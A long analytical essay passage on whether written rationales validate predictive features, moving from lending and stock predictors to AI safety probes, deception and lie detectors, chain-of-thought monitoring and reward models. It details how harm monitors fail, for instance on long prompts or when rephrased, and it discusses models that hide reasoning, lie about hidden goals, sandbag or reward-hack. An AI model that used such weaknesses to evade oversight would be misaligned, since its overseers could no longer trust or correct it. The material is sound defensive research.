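| Stock returns | A published economic explanation | Seldom | Later years, wiser investors | No |
| Genetic scores | Evidence of what a piece of DNA does | Yes, though not for each trait | Ancestry | Somewhat |
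| Climate | The physics of moist air | Yes, thoroughly | Up to eight degrees of warming | A lot |

Theory may help most when it is well tested, when conditions change a lot, and when there is little data to mine for features. We can't separate the effects of these conditions with four cases, because climate science has both the best-tested theory and the largest shift in conditions. The details within each field are more informative, and some don't fit this pattern.

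Basing a predictor on a well-tested theory does not guarantee that it will last. Climate researchers forced a network to obey the conservation laws exactly, and it still failed in warmer climates, even though those laws are among the best-supported ideas in science. Relative humidity helped because it corrects for the quantity that warming changes. A rigorous theory may also be poorly tested. The most mathematical explanations in finance reproduced many patterns in past data, but that did not show that real investors worried about the risks those explanations described.

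The size of the shift explains when theory helps better within fields than between them. Climate networks without physical inputs worked under one or two degrees of warming. Some networks that relied mainly on the speed of winds or ocean currents worked under more, perhaps because warming barely changes those speeds. In genetics, the gains were largest in people of African ancestry, for whom scores developed on Europeans usually lose the most accuracy. But stock predictors lost half their returns, a large change, and theory did not help. A large shift makes a correct theory more useful, but it can also increase the errors caused by a wrong one.

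The amount of data mattered for questionnaires, where empirical keys became as stable as the alternatives once developers had about 1,000 people, and for genetics, where annotations added most to small studies. Climate is the exception, because the networks failed despite having plenty of training data. All of it came from a cold climate, so more of the same would not have helped them predict a warm one. Variety seems to matter more than quantity, as it did for the questionnaire whose items had to work in several firms before anyone relied on them.

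A rule that accepted any respectable theory would have approved the risk-based stock predictors, so regulators would need to ask how the theory had performed in tests. Lenders and employers would often struggle to answer, because an explanation of why phone brand predicts default, or why writing dates in full predicts careful work, is much more like the explanations in finance journals than like the physics of humid air.

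## Can a written rationale separate sound features from spurious ones?

If a rule requires a rationale for each feature, someone has to review the rationales. Reviewers will reject some good ones and accept some bad ones, so their review has two error rates, like a medical screening test.

Suppose a lender proposes 100 features for predicting default. Eighty are sound and 20 are spurious, meaning they predict default only by luck or through circumstances specific to the training data. If reviewers accept the rationales for 95% of the sound features and 80% of the spurious ones, 76 sound and 16 spurious features pass. The spurious share falls only from 20% to about 17%, and four of the eight rejected features are sound.

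Kamitani and Shirakawa (2026), in *Phantom Evidence*, apply Bayes's theorem to this kind of problem. For the lender's features, it gives

odds of sound after review = odds before × P(accepted | sound) / P(accepted | spurious)

If reviewers accept 95% of sound features and 80% of spurious ones, the odds that a feature is sound rise only from 4 before review to 4.75 after acceptance (a factor of 0.95/0.80, or about 1.19). Even if reviewers accepted every sound feature, 16.7% of the accepted features would still be spurious. To bring that share down to 5% while still accepting 95% of sound features, reviewers would have to accept only 20% of spurious ones. The most important number is therefore how often reviewers find a bad rationale convincing.

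A developer can also draft several rationales and submit them until one passes. Suppose reviewers accept a given rationale for a spurious feature 20% of the time, and the developer has five unrelated rationales to try. The chance that at least one passes is 1 − 0.8⁵, or about 67%. If the lender did this for all 100 features, the spurious share of the accepted set would be about 14%.

### Convincing explanations are cheap

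In 1949 the sociologist Paul Lazarsfeld reviewed *The American Soldier*, a large study of US troops in the Second World War. He listed several findings, each with a reason, then revealed that the study had found the opposite in every case. One of the false findings was that soldiers from the countryside were in better spirits than soldiers from cities, because they were more used to hardship. Lazarsfeld remarked that readers would have called the true results obvious too. He did not count how many readers believed the false ones, so this was a demonstration rather than an experiment.

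Kesari and Verstraete draw on Selbst and Barocas, who wrote in 2018 that intuition is "the typical bridge from explanation to normative assessment". People learn what a model does, find that it makes sense to them, and approve it. Selbst and Barocas had an experience much like that of Lazarsfeld's readers while writing about a neural network that distinguished wolves from huskies by detecting snow in photo backgrounds. They disagreed about which animal had been standing in the snow until they checked the source and found it was the wolves. They concluded that the explanation would have been just as compelling if it had been the huskies.

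When a feature is merely strange, people can find a story to fit either result. In one employer's data, workers who had installed a browser that did not come with their computer stayed longer in their jobs. An executive suggested that such people make active choices. If they had left sooner, someone could have said that people who reject the default browser also look for a better employer. Reviewers therefore need a default policy for strange features. Kim would exclude them if the model has a disparate impact and nobody can explain them, as would Grimmelmann and Westreich, but this would remove some sound features. Engineers who inspect a model for obvious errors tend to keep strange features, including the spurious ones.

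Language models have made explanations much easier to produce. In *AI-Powered (Finance) Scholarship*, Novy-Marx and Velikov (2025) started with 31,460 candidate predictors of stock returns, built from company accounts, of which 96 passed a series of statistical tests. One language model gave each of these a respectable name, such as "Operating Liquidity Margin" for current assets divided by a measure of earnings. Another wrote three complete papers about each, with different hypotheses to explain the same returns. The mining and testing took about a day of computing, and writing the papers took minutes. The 288 papers cite real literature but occasionally include invented references. Their listed author is "I. M. Harking", a reference to HARKing, which means hypothesising after the results are known.

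In a later version, Novy-Marx and Velikov had the model write four papers per predictor. One explained the returns by the slow spread of information among investors, one by companies' production decisions and one by the risks consumers face, while the fourth could use any theory. These explanations have different implications for how long the returns should last, so a reviewer who accepted whichever paper they were given would learn very little about when the predictor might fail.

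The 96 predictors had passed demanding tests, so they were not necessarily spurious. The experiment shows how easily a developer can obtain a rationale, but it does not measure how often reviewers would believe one.

### Judging real and fake explanations

The closest measurement of both error rates comes from biology. *Evaluation of large language models for discovery of gene set function* (Hu, Alkhairy and colleagues, 2024) gave language models lists of genes and asked what the genes do together. Some lists came from a standard database of gene functions, and others were random. The models could answer that the genes were unrelated. GPT-4 gave a confident or fairly confident answer for 98% of the real lists and declined to name 87% of the random ones. Reviewers with those error rates would reduce the lender's share of spurious features from 20% to about 3%. Two other models, Gemini Pro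 and Mixtral, also gave confident answers for random lists.

GPT-4 had an easier task than a credit reviewer would. Biologists had already published the real functions, and a random list of genes has no pattern to explain, whereas a spurious feature comes with a correlation that a reviewer may be tempted to explain. *Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* (2026) suggests that prior reading can matter a lot. It tested a small open-weight model on pairs of rival explanations, including Einstein's and Lorentz's, asking which one reinterpreted the accepted picture. The model was right 87% of the time when it could see the names, but only 48% of the time, about chance, when they were disguised. The test used only five pairs, and larger models may do better, but there is no literature on a newly mined feature for a model to remember.

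Reviewers judge a conclusion more accurately when they can see how the developer reached it. Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah (2025), in *The More You Automate, the Less You See*, studied AI systems that carry out research and write it up. Some of this research had hidden flaws, such as choosing which experiments to report by their scores on the test data. A language model that read only the finished paper correctly classified the research as flawed or sound 51% of the time. When it also had the system's logs and code, its accuracy rose to 74%. *Winning Reviews, Losing Discovery?* (2026) reports 53.7% and 81.5% for a later version of the audit, on a set where guessing would score 50%. Similarly, a reviewer who sees only a lender's finished rationale cannot tell whether it was the developer's first explanation or fifth, or how many features the developer tried.

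Requiring citations may not help much unless someone checks them. For 22% of the references GPT-4 supplied in the gene study, human reviewers could not confirm from the title or abstract that the reference supported GPT-4's statement. According to *Compound Deception in Elite Peer Review* (2026), at least 53 papers accepted in 2025 by NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, contained fabricated citations. Three to five experts had reviewed each paper. The 53 papers are about 1% of those accepted, and this count doesn't show how many fabrications the reviewers caught.

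A sincere developer may also give an unreliable rationale. *LLMs Should Not Yet Be Credited with Decision Explanation* (2026) points out that people can give convincing reasons for choices that an experimenter has secretly switched. It argues more generally that a plausible rationale doesn't establish where a decision came from.

### Rationales that can turn out to be wrong

A rationale can still be informative. Novy-Marx and Velikov defend explanations written after a discovery, noting that Newton supposedly saw the apple fall before he had a theory of gravity. They think such an explanation should be judged partly by the predictions it makes beyond the finding it was designed to explain. Newton's theory also applied to the planets. Developers can run several kinds of tests that a rationale could fail.

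In *Can AI Do Financial Research?* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026), an AI agent proposed 280 stock predictors and had to state a mechanism and the direction of the effect for each before seeing the result. Stating the direction is a modest but real test, since a useless predictor will go the wrong way about half the time. In one case the agent predicted how companies' profit per dollar of research spending would relate to their stock returns, found a strong effect in the opposite direction, and abandoned the idea.

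Of the 280 proposals, 159 had a statistically significant effect in the predicted direction, 38 added something beyond the others, and about six to nine passed the strictest tests. Some of the rest may be real effects that were already known. Still, stating a mechanism in advance clearly did not replace testing. The agent also revised its ideas using results from the same historical data, so its later rationales were not truly written in advance. In addition, the language model's training data may have included descriptions of successful predictors.

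A developer who found a feature by mining data can still write a rationale for it before testing the feature on a new sample, such as data from another employer or the next year's loans.

Fixing the test in advance also protects careful people from their own mistakes. *Similarity Gates Approve Reversals* (2026) studied embeddings, the lists of numbers that software uses to represent a text's meaning. In all 180 comparisons, reversing a statement changed its embedding less than restating it in other words. But the reversals shared most of their words with the original and the restatements shared few, which could explain the difference. The researchers had designed their study to expose this problem, and it still misled them twice. They caught it through an adversarial review whose scoring rules they had fixed beforehand. Most of their recorded predictions about which claims were safest were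 wrong.

One way to test a rationale is to work out where the feature should fail if the rationale is true. If the brand of an applicant's phone predicts default only because it reflects income, it should stop predicting default among applicants with the same income. If it still does, the rationale is wrong or incomplete. The same check could help separate the two explanations for motor oil. If the choice of oil reflects carefulness rather than wealth, it should still predict default among equally wealthy customers.

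To separate sound features from spurious ones, a rationale has to make a specific prediction. *Historical Backtesting for Scientific Question Discovery* (2026) compared research questions in astronomy with papers published from 2021 to 2026. When a language model proposed the questions directly, later papers partly addressed 90% of them but fully answered none, and refuted none of their premises. A rationale such as "phone brand reflects financial circumstances" is similarly vague, because almost any result would be compatible with it.

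A negative control is a case where the proposed mechanism is absent, so the effect should be absent too. Kamitani and Shirakawa trace the idea to Francis Bacon, who wanted investigators to check that a property is absent where it should be. They recommend running the entire analysis on such cases, including the step that selects the best result, to measure how often it produces a convincing result when there is no real effect. A regulator could test its reviewers similarly by including invented features, or real ones with the direction reversed, among those they review.

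Repantis, Gawde and Singh (2026), in *Measurement Under Selection*, used controls of this kind to look for patterns in a language model's mistakes, such as more errors on long questions. They fixed a list of properties and shuffled each property's labels at random to create decoys. They used the decoys to estimate how large a difference could arise by chance, kept only the properties with larger differences, and checked those on new examples. In simulations based on one benchmark, with no real patterns present, their method selected at least one false pattern 23.0% of the time before the second check and 8.5% after it. A standard correction for testing many properties reduced these rates to 4.6% and 1.4%. With so few examples, their method also usually missed real differences of 5 to 15 percentage points.

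Shuffling can show only whether a result is due to luck, because it destroys every correlation, including those that a shortcut depends on. Detecting a shortcut requires a control that removes the supposed mechanism and leaves everything else in place. The knee X-ray study, in which networks predicted whether patients avoid beer, used such a control.

*UNMASK* (Ravuru and Srivastava, 2026) tested classifiers that decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. In the training data, the word "never" is associated with contradiction, though a sentence can contain "never" without contradicting anything. Without seeing the correct answers, a language model proposed suspicious patterns like this one and wrote a short piece of code to detect each. The researchers kept the patterns that were associated with an answer in two separate parts of the data. Another model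 then edited sentences to remove a pattern while preserving the relation between the sentences, and the researchers measured whether the classifier's prediction changed.

Nine of ten patterns influenced the classifier BERT, but only six influenced RoBERTa, a similar model trained on the same examples. In a separate test, none of the suspected patterns influenced classifiers that label reviews as positive or negative. So a correlation in the data did not show that a particular model had learned to use it.

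Editing an input is different from running the trials needed for level 5 (evidence from intervention). Changing the phone brand in a loan application would show whether the predictor uses it, but not whether owning a different phone would change the applicant's chance of default. The sentence experiment could identify shortcuts because the researchers knew the edit should not change the correct answer, which a lender seldom knows.

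### Which checks would have caught known shortcuts?

The table applies these checks to misleading patterns in medicine and flu forecasting.

| Pattern | A check that would probably have exposed it | A check that could have missed it |
|---|---|---|
| Rulers beside melanomas | Cover the mole and see whether the network still finds cancer | A rationale written in advance, which would have said that the network examines the mole |
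| Hospital identity in chest X-rays | Test on images with pneumonia equally common at each hospital | Erasing the text markers, since the patient's position can also give the hospital away |
| Winter search terms in Google Flu Trends | Predict that searches will follow flu outside winter too | Shuffled decoys, because the winter correlation was real |
| Asthma and a lower risk of death from pneumonia | Predict that the advantage will disappear without intensive care, and look for such patients | Changing the asthma entry in a record, which shows only that the model uses it |

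A written rationale would not have caught the ruler by itself, and reviewers would probably have approved the rationale. But someone had to say that the evidence should be in the mole before anyone could think of covering the mole as a test. Testers can use a rationale to decide what to check, even if reviewers can learn almost nothing about whether it is true by reading it. This requires saying what a feature is, which is much harder when a neural network has learned its own features and nobody has reliable labels for them.

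## What would the requirement mean for AI safety classifiers?

AI companies use safety classifiers to flag harmful requests, harmful answers and dishonest behaviour by their own models. These classifiers learn their features from raw text or from another neural network's internal activations. Because the features have no names, anyone asking for a causal rationale would first have to decide what the rationale should describe.

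### How the classifiers work

Some classifiers read text. A developer can train a model on prompts that people have labelled harmful or harmless, or instruct a general language model to judge each prompt. Both methods also work on a chatbot's answers. But running a second language model on every conversation is expensive. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) estimates that it could double the cost if the second model is about as capable as the one it checks.

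A probe is much cheaper because it uses numbers that the monitored model has already computed. A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each of its layers it represents every token as a long list of numbers, called an activation vector, h. A linear probe gives each number a weight and adds up the results:

score = w·h + b

Here w is the list of weights and b is a constant, and the developer finds both by fitting them to labelled examples. Real vectors have thousands of entries, but suppose these have two, with w = (0.6, 0.8), b = −2 and h = (5, 0). The score is 3 − 2 = 1, which a standard formula converts into a probability of 73%. Geometrically, w is a direction, and the score depends on how far h lies along it.

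Google used the findings of Kramár and colleagues when it deployed probes in its Gemini models to detect requests for help with hacking. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) describes internal monitoring that uses activation probes as its first layer and a model-based reviewer as its next. Kramár and colleagues tested a similar combination, in which the probe decided the clear cases and passed the uncertain 8% to a language model. Together the two made fewer errors than either did alone, though the margins of error were wide.

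A rationale for a probe could describe its training examples, the concept its direction represents, or the circuit (the computations inside the monitored model that produce the activations). For a probe that detects lies, the developer might write one of the following.

| Subject of the rationale | What the developer might write | How it could be wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Training contrast | The two sets of examples differ only in whether the speaker is lying | They also differ in length, topic or source |
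| Concept | A high score means that the model is stating something it takes to be false | A high score means that the model is playing a character |
| Circuit | Earlier layers compare the statement with a stored fact and record a mismatch along w | Disabling those computations leaves the score unchanged |

### What harm probes learned from their examples

A poorly chosen contrast between harmful and harmless training examples can make a probe unreliable even if it looks nearly perfect in testing. Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *False Sense of Security*, trained probes on seven open-weight models with 4 billion to 72 billion parameters. Their harmless examples came from Alpaca, a collection of ordinary instructions, and their harmful ones from either BeaverTailsEval or ForbiddenQuestions. The probes were right about 99% of the time on held-out prompts from the same collections.

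The researchers then tested the probes on two other collections, HarmBench and AdvBench, which contain only harmful prompts. The probes recognised between 0% and 43% of them. One probe on a 27-billion-parameter model missed every prompt in HarmBench after scoring 99.4% on its own collections. Probes on bigger models did not consistently do better, and those on Llama's 70-billion-parameter model did worse than those on its 8-billion-parameter one.

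To find out what the probes had learned, Wang and colleagues trained new ones on several collections of harmful prompts and had GPT-4o replace the dangerous words in those prompts. "How to make a bomb" became "How to make a bread". The probes correctly classified only 8% to 37% of the altered prompts as harmless. When GPT-4o also rephrased the altered prompts from AdvBench and HarmBench, accuracy rose to 83% to 100%. Some of the altered prompts were odd English, which may have caused some of the errors, but the improvement after rephrasing suggests that the probes relied heavily on how a request was phrased.

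The probes also reacted to single words, raising false alarms on 40% to 80% of a set of harmless prompts with alarming vocabulary, such as a question about how to kill (stop) a Python process. A classifier that only counted words and short phrases was right 84% to 100% of the time on the original collections, so a classifier could score well there from wording alone.

This resembles the case of the COVID-19 networks whose positive and negative X-rays came from different hospitals. ForbiddenQuestions consists of questions, Alpaca mostly of instructions, and AdvBench mostly of harmful instructions. A probe that had learned only to tell questions from instructions would do very well on the first two but call nearly everything in AdvBench harmless. Wang and colleagues did not test this explanation, but it fits their results. A reviewer could have raised the concern by reading a page of each collection,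 without knowing anything about neural networks.

When Wang and colleagues asked three of the models whether prompts were harmful, the models did much better than the probes, answering correctly at least 96.5% of the time. The prompt collections are public, so the models may have seen some of the prompts in training. Still, it seems the models could recognise harm and the probes had learned something else. All the prompts were in English, so the study does not show how harm probes transfer between languages.

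In 2018 Lucas Dixon and colleagues at Jigsaw, a Google unit, found that a classifier for toxic comments gave high scores to harmless sentences containing words such as "gay", because those words appeared mostly in insults in its training data. They reduced these errors by adding harmless text with the same words to the training data. They had to work out which words were misleading the classifier, but did not need to explain any of its internal features.

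### A lie detector that transferred

Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026) applied the same remedy on a much larger scale in *Telling FIBS*. They assembled 163,016 transcripts from 28 families of examples, each labelled by whether the assistant states something it has reason to think is false. In most cases the evidence is in the transcript, for example when the assistant misreports a fact it was given earlier.

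They designed many of the examples to separate lying from the things that usually accompany it. In one family, an assistant gives an honest or a deceptive answer, and the user then asks whether it was accurate. The assistant says yes or no, which produces four combinations:

| Original answer | "Yes, it was accurate" | "No, it was not" |
|---|---|---|
| Honest | Honest | Lie |
| Deceptive | Lie | Honest |

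A probe cannot find the lies here by learning that "yes" is honest or that deceptive conversations end in lies. The researchers also included equal numbers of lies and honest statements, and controlled for transcript length and the number of messages. Where a model had written its own lies, they added text it had not written, so the probe could not use authorship as a clue.

The most striking test used two models that both denied having the same hidden goal. One had been trained to have the goal, so its denial was a lie, while the other's denial was true. The visible text gave no clue which model was lying, so a probe could not rely on wording. The best probe separated the lies from the honest denials with an AUC of 99.5%. At a threshold chosen on the original kind of data, it flagged 94% of the lies and 3% of the honest denials. It might conceivably have detected traces of the training that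 gave one model its goal, rather than the lie itself.

The probes also transferred to detecting sabotage in long software tasks, with an AUC of 98.7%, and adding training data generally improved that result. Most of the training examples are artificial, and few include written reasoning, so detection could be harder in real deployments. A developer has to fit a new probe to each model because activations differ between them, but most of the labels depend only on the transcript and can be reused.

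The probe that did best is a small neural network that combines activations from many tokens and six layers. The researchers chose it partly because it makes few assumptions about how a model represents concepts. It has no single direction that someone could label "lying", so a rule that required a name for every feature would probably reject it, though a rule that required a rationale for the training contrast could approve it.

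### When prompts get longer

Developers also need to state how a classifier combines evidence. The simplest probes score each token and average the scores over the prompt. Suppose a harmful request has 20 tokens that score 8 each, and the tokens of ordinary computer code score −1 each. The request alone averages 8. If the prompt also contains 900,000 tokens of code, the average falls to (160 − 900,000)/900,020, or almost exactly −1, and the probe classifies the prompt as harmless.

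Kramár and colleagues measured this effect with hacking requests in short prompts and prompts of up to about a million tokens. They also counted false alarms on ordinary coding requests and legitimate security questions, such as how a famous data breach happened.

| Classifier | Harmful, short: missed | Harmful, long: missed | Ordinary coding: false alarms | Security questions: false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
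| Probe, plain average | 13.7% | 99.1% | 1.1% | 11.4% |
| Probe, learned weighting of tokens | 10.0% | 87.9% | 0.3% | 10.1% |
| Same, also trained on long prompts | 9.4% | 1.3% | 0.6% | 7.0% |
| Probe, highest-scoring passage | 8.6% | 3.0% | 0.7% | 6.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash reading the text | 8.6% | 6.1% | 0.3% | 14.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite reading the text | 11.4% | 55.4% | 0.7% | 25.5% |

Two repairs worked well. Training on long prompts required no theory, but it multiplied the cost of training by 22. The other repair scores ten-token passages and uses the highest score, so it needs only short training prompts. It reflects a fact about the target: one harmful request makes a prompt harmful, however much harmless text surrounds it. A developer who had written that down could have predicted that averaging would fail on long prompts.

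The same fact does not show which alternative is best. Suppose a probe wrongly gives a high score to one harmless token in a million, these errors are independent, and the probe flags every prompt that contains one. It will flag about 0.02% of harmless 200-token prompts but 59% of harmless 900,000-token ones. One of the probes Kramár and colleagues built from single-token maximums missed no long harmful prompts but flagged 82% of the harmless ones. They still needed tests to find a version that avoided both errors.

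Models that read text can also be unreliable. The smaller of the two Gemini models missed more than half of the long harmful prompts, and both flagged more legitimate security questions than any probe in the table did.

### Can a direction be given a name?

*Caught in the Act* (Boxo, Yoo and colleagues, 2025) found between 20 and nearly 100 "deception directions", depending on the model, although researchers often speak of a single one. The search repeatedly found one direction, removed it from the activations and looked for another. The best probes distinguished deceptive from honest arguments more than 90% of the time, but probes on the smallest models, with 1.5 billion parameters, did no better than chance.

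Different directions may represent different kinds of deception. *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (2026) compares 2,000 deception probes and attributes 70.6% of the variation in their performance to the design of the system prompt, the standing instructions given to a model. Choosing a single probe for all kinds of deception raised the AUC by 3.2 percentage points. Matching probes to particular kinds raised it by up to 10.8 points, but the best matches were chosen after seeing the results. Probes that share the broad label "deception" may therefore differ in where they work.

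More specific descriptions can help. In *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection*, Yoo and Skapars (2026) trained a probe on role-playing scenarios and tested it on three new datasets. Two involved an AI trader hiding its use of inside information, and the third involved a model deliberately doing badly on a test. The probe's AUC was 87.4% and 70.6% on the trading datasets and 60.6% on the third. Random guessing would give 50% on each.

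The researchers then found the 100 directions along which the activations from the role-playing data varied most. For each direction, they gave a language model the eight examples with the highest values and the eight with the lowest, and had it describe the difference and rate from 1 to 10 how likely that difference was to carry over to other kinds of deception. They kept the 19 directions that received the highest score in two separate runs and trained a new probe using only those.

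The AUC rose from 70.6% to 88.1% on the harder trading dataset, but only from 60.6% to 66.2% on the deliberate failures. The best selection the researchers could find with labelled examples from the new datasets reached 92.9% and 83.2%, respectively. Choosing the 19 directions with the most variation did much worse than choosing by description, so the improvement did not come just from using fewer directions.

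This is probably the most direct evidence that written descriptions can improve a safety classifier before anyone has data from the new setting. Although the descriptions were level 2 rationales (plausible link) that a language model wrote from 16 examples each, they helped identify features that transferred. But the study used one fairly small model and one training dataset. It also used the descriptions to choose among features and then tested the result, rather than treating the descriptions as proof that a feature was sound.

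### Plausible labels for random networks

An interpretation method can also produce convincing descriptions when there is nothing to discover. A popular tool, the sparse autoencoder, rewrites each activation vector as a combination of a few features from a large learned dictionary. A language model then labels each feature, for example as "legal terms", based on the text that activates it. Researchers score the label by how well it predicts which other text will activate the feature.

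*Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2025) applies this procedure to language models with random weights. These models have learned nothing, but their features received scores similar to those from trained models. This can happen because text has patterns of its own, and a random network preserves some of them. A feature that responds to the word "never" can be labelled accurately even if the network makes no use of it.

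A good label score therefore shows that a description fits the examples, which is measurement evidence (level 3). It does not show that the model has learned the concept or uses it. Developers can run the whole labelling procedure on a random network as a negative control, and *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) similarly tests whether sparse autoencoders beat random baselines. The descriptions in Yoo and Skapars' study had more support than a label score alone provides, because probes built from them did better on new data.

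### Testing whether a feature has an effect

To test a causal claim about a direction, researchers change the activations while the model is running and see what it does. If w has length 1, they can remove the direction or add more of it:

removed: h′ = h − (w·h)w

added: h′ = h + αw

where α sets the size of the change. In the earlier example, w·h is 3, so removing the direction turns (5, 0) into (3.2, −2.4). The probe's score falls from 1 to −2, but that happens by construction and proves nothing. The question is whether the model now lies less often. Researchers should also remove a random direction for comparison, since any damage to the activations might change the model's behaviour.

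Yoo and Skapars cite 2024 work by Andy Arditi and colleagues, who found that a single direction largely controlled whether chat models refused requests. Removing it suppressed refusals, and adding it made the models refuse harmless requests. This is evidence from intervention (level 5) and supports calling that direction a refusal feature. Yoo and Skapars acknowledge that they did not run this test on their own directions, so they cannot say whether the model uses those directions when it deceives.

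A negative result is harder to interpret. If a model represents deception along dozens of directions, removing one may change nothing because the others carry the same information. Explaining the circuit would take even more work, because researchers would have to trace which earlier computations produce the activation and test each step.

A detector may not need features that affect behaviour, just as a doctor can diagnose a disease from its symptoms. A direction could reveal a lie as a by-product of lying, without helping to produce it. By the invariance argument, a direction that the model uses should last longer, because further training could remove a by-product without changing how the model lies. The transfer results for probes do not yet test this, because they do not compare directions that passed an intervention test with directions that failed one.

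### The rationale for reading a model's reasoning

The clearest causal rationale in this field is for classifiers that check a language model's chain of thought, the reasoning many models write out before they answer or act, for signs of bad intentions. A model passes each token through a fixed number of layers, which limits how many steps that build on each other it can perform before writing something down. For a long enough problem, it has to write intermediate results and read them back, much as a person needs paper to multiply two eight-digit numbers. The written steps then help cause the action, so a harmful plan that needs many steps should leave evidence in them.

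*Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025) calls monitoring a model's written reasoning a unique opportunity for AI safety but warns that it may be fragile. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* found that such monitoring can be far more effective than monitoring only actions and outputs.

This rationale includes its own failure condition. If a model can do a task without writing anything down, its written reasoning may have little to do with what it does. *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026) turns this kind of argument into something close to a level 4 document (stated causal position). It sets out five conditions that must all hold for monitoring to work, and for each it gives a way the condition can fail and an indicator to track it. When several indicators show trouble, the developer can identify where monitoring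 first failed by finding the earliest broken condition.

Researchers can measure the condition about difficulty by giving models problems and not letting them write any working. The Chinese news site 凤凰网 reports in *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026) that, without written working, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes. The limit was about 6 minutes for the models that the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) had tested earlier. In *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), AISI reported in December that several of the properties that make monitoring possible are weakening. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues write in the accompanying technical report, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (2026), that some are weakening faster than they had expected.

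In OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026), Jeffrey Wang and colleagues expect written reasoning to become harder to monitor as models improve. They found that models that were better at predicting text after their initial training could also reason better without writing, as could models with certain changes in architecture. Later stages of training can increase a model's ability to control what its reasoning reveals. The researchers call their measurements of both abilities imperfect proxies.

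A developer with this rationale knows what to measure before the monitor starts missing things, as does a lender that has recorded why it uses phone brand. But the rationale does not establish how difficult a task must be before a model has to write down its reasoning. The 40-minute estimate comes from mathematics problems, so it does not show how much harmful planning a model could do without writing it down.

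## What would the requirement mean for reward models?

A reward model evaluates another model's writing, as a safety classifier does, but it also shapes what that model learns to write. It predicts which answers people or a fixed rule would rate best, and developers train a language model to write answers that the reward model scores highly. Training reinforces whatever raises the score, whether or not the developers meant it to count, so a shortcut that does little harm in a classifier can do a lot of harm in a reward model.

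### From comparisons to a training target

To fit a reward model, developers usually show people a question with two answers, a and b, and record which one they prefer. The reward model gives each answer a score, r, and a formula turns the difference into a probability:

P(a preferred to b) = σ(r(a) − r(b)), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ)

If response a scores 2 and response b scores 1, the predicted chance that a rater prefers a is σ(2 − 1), or about 73%. Developers adjust the reward model to make the recorded choices as probable as possible.

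Suppose raters pick the longer of two equally good answers 60% of the time. The best-fitting reward model then scores the longer answer about 0.4 higher, because σ(0.4) is about 0.6. Rewarding length makes the model more accurate on held-out comparisons by the same raters, so an accuracy test favours models that do it.

Developers can use a trained reward model's scores in two ways. In best-of-N selection, the language model writes N answers and the developer keeps the one with the highest score. In reinforcement learning, the developer repeatedly adjusts the language model to make high-scoring answers more likely, usually with a penalty for drifting too far from the original model. In the loan example, an outside event, the release of a cheap phone, broke the link between phone brand and default. A reward model causes its own distribution shift, because using it changes the answers it has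 to score.

If the trained model gets a higher score without doing better at what the score is meant to measure, researchers call it reward hacking.

### When those being judged can respond

The same problem arises when people know that a predictor is judging them. *Strategic Classification is Causal Modeling in Disguise* (Miller, Milli and Hardt, 2019) distinguishes improvement, where a person's response raises the target, from gaming, where it raises only the prediction. The paper measures improvement as the change in the target's average value after people respond.

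Miller and colleagues give the example of a company that screens programmers by how much they contribute to open-source software. If contributing makes people more skilled, applicants who contribute more will become better programmers. But if skilled people just like to contribute, extra contributions will raise applicants' scores without improving their skill. Both accounts fit the same past data. Miller and colleagues proved that anyone who could reliably design predictors that reward improvement could also use them to work out which features cause which. Designing such predictors is therefore at least as hard as discovering the causal structure.

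However, a predictor can reward improvement without using any causal features. Suppose practice raises skill, skill raises contributions, and the company scores only contributions. If practising makes contributing easier, the easiest way to get a high score may be to do both. In one example that fits the paper's model, applicants raise their contributions by 1.25 units and their practice by 0.75, which raises their skill by 0.75. If practice doesn't make contributing easier, they raise only their contributions and their skill stays the same. The effect of a score therefore depends on the easiest way to raise it, as well as on the causal position of its features.

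*The Role of Causal Features in Strategic Classification for Robustness and Alignment* (Góis, Hegde et al., 2026) shows when a predictor restricted to causes does best. Suppose everyone who earns over $50,000 repays a loan and nobody who earns under $30,000 does. In between, repayment depends on something the bank can't see, such as help from relatives. The bank could lend only to people who earn over $50,000. If applicants in the uncertain range want the loan enough to raise their income that far, they will repay it, and the bank will make no mistakes. If the bank also gives credit for an expensive phone, some of them will borrow a phone instead of raising their income.

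Under these assumptions, the causal predictor still makes no errors when later applicants try even harder. This property would be valuable in a reward model, since training can search for a high score much more persistently than a loan applicant can. But the proof assumes that enough effort always produces a good outcome. A language model that doesn't know a fact can't get it right by trying harder, although it can learn to sound more certain. Góis and colleagues also show that, without their strictest assumptions, dropping non-causal features loses information, and the bank must weigh that loss against the risk of gaming. They tested their theory only on synthetic data.

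These results are consistent with Nastl and Hardt's finding that predictors with all features did best on 16 tasks. Those tasks used stored records, so the people recorded could not respond to the predictor.

### Faking a high income in Nairobi

In *Manipulation-Robust Prediction*, Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight (2025) tested a different remedy on people who were paid to game a predictor. They built an app that recorded how 1,557 people in Kenya used their phones. Lenders there use similar data to decide who gets a loan, and some borrowers have learned to exploit this. One man spent several months using 30 SIM cards to work out a lender's rule, then took $30,000 in a day.

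In some weeks, the researchers paid everyone the same amount regardless of how they used their phones. In others, they paid for one specific behaviour, such as 12 shillings (about 12 US cents) for each incoming call, to see how easily people could change it. They then offered people up to 1,000 shillings if the app predicted, for instance, that they had a high income. The standard rule for income added money for each call a person made, subtracted money for each text sent, and added a little for each text received.

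The researchers assumed that the cost of changing a behaviour rises with the square of the change. A person who wants the most money will then change the behaviour by

payment per action / cost

The researchers estimate the cost at 0.035 for outgoing texts and 0.48 for outgoing calls. The standard rule deducted about 0.4 cents for each text and paid about 0.6 cents for each call, so the formula predicts that a typical person would send 11 fewer texts a week but make only one more call. The researchers used these estimates to fit a second rule that accounted for how people would respond. It kept most of the weight on calls and reduced the weight on texts.

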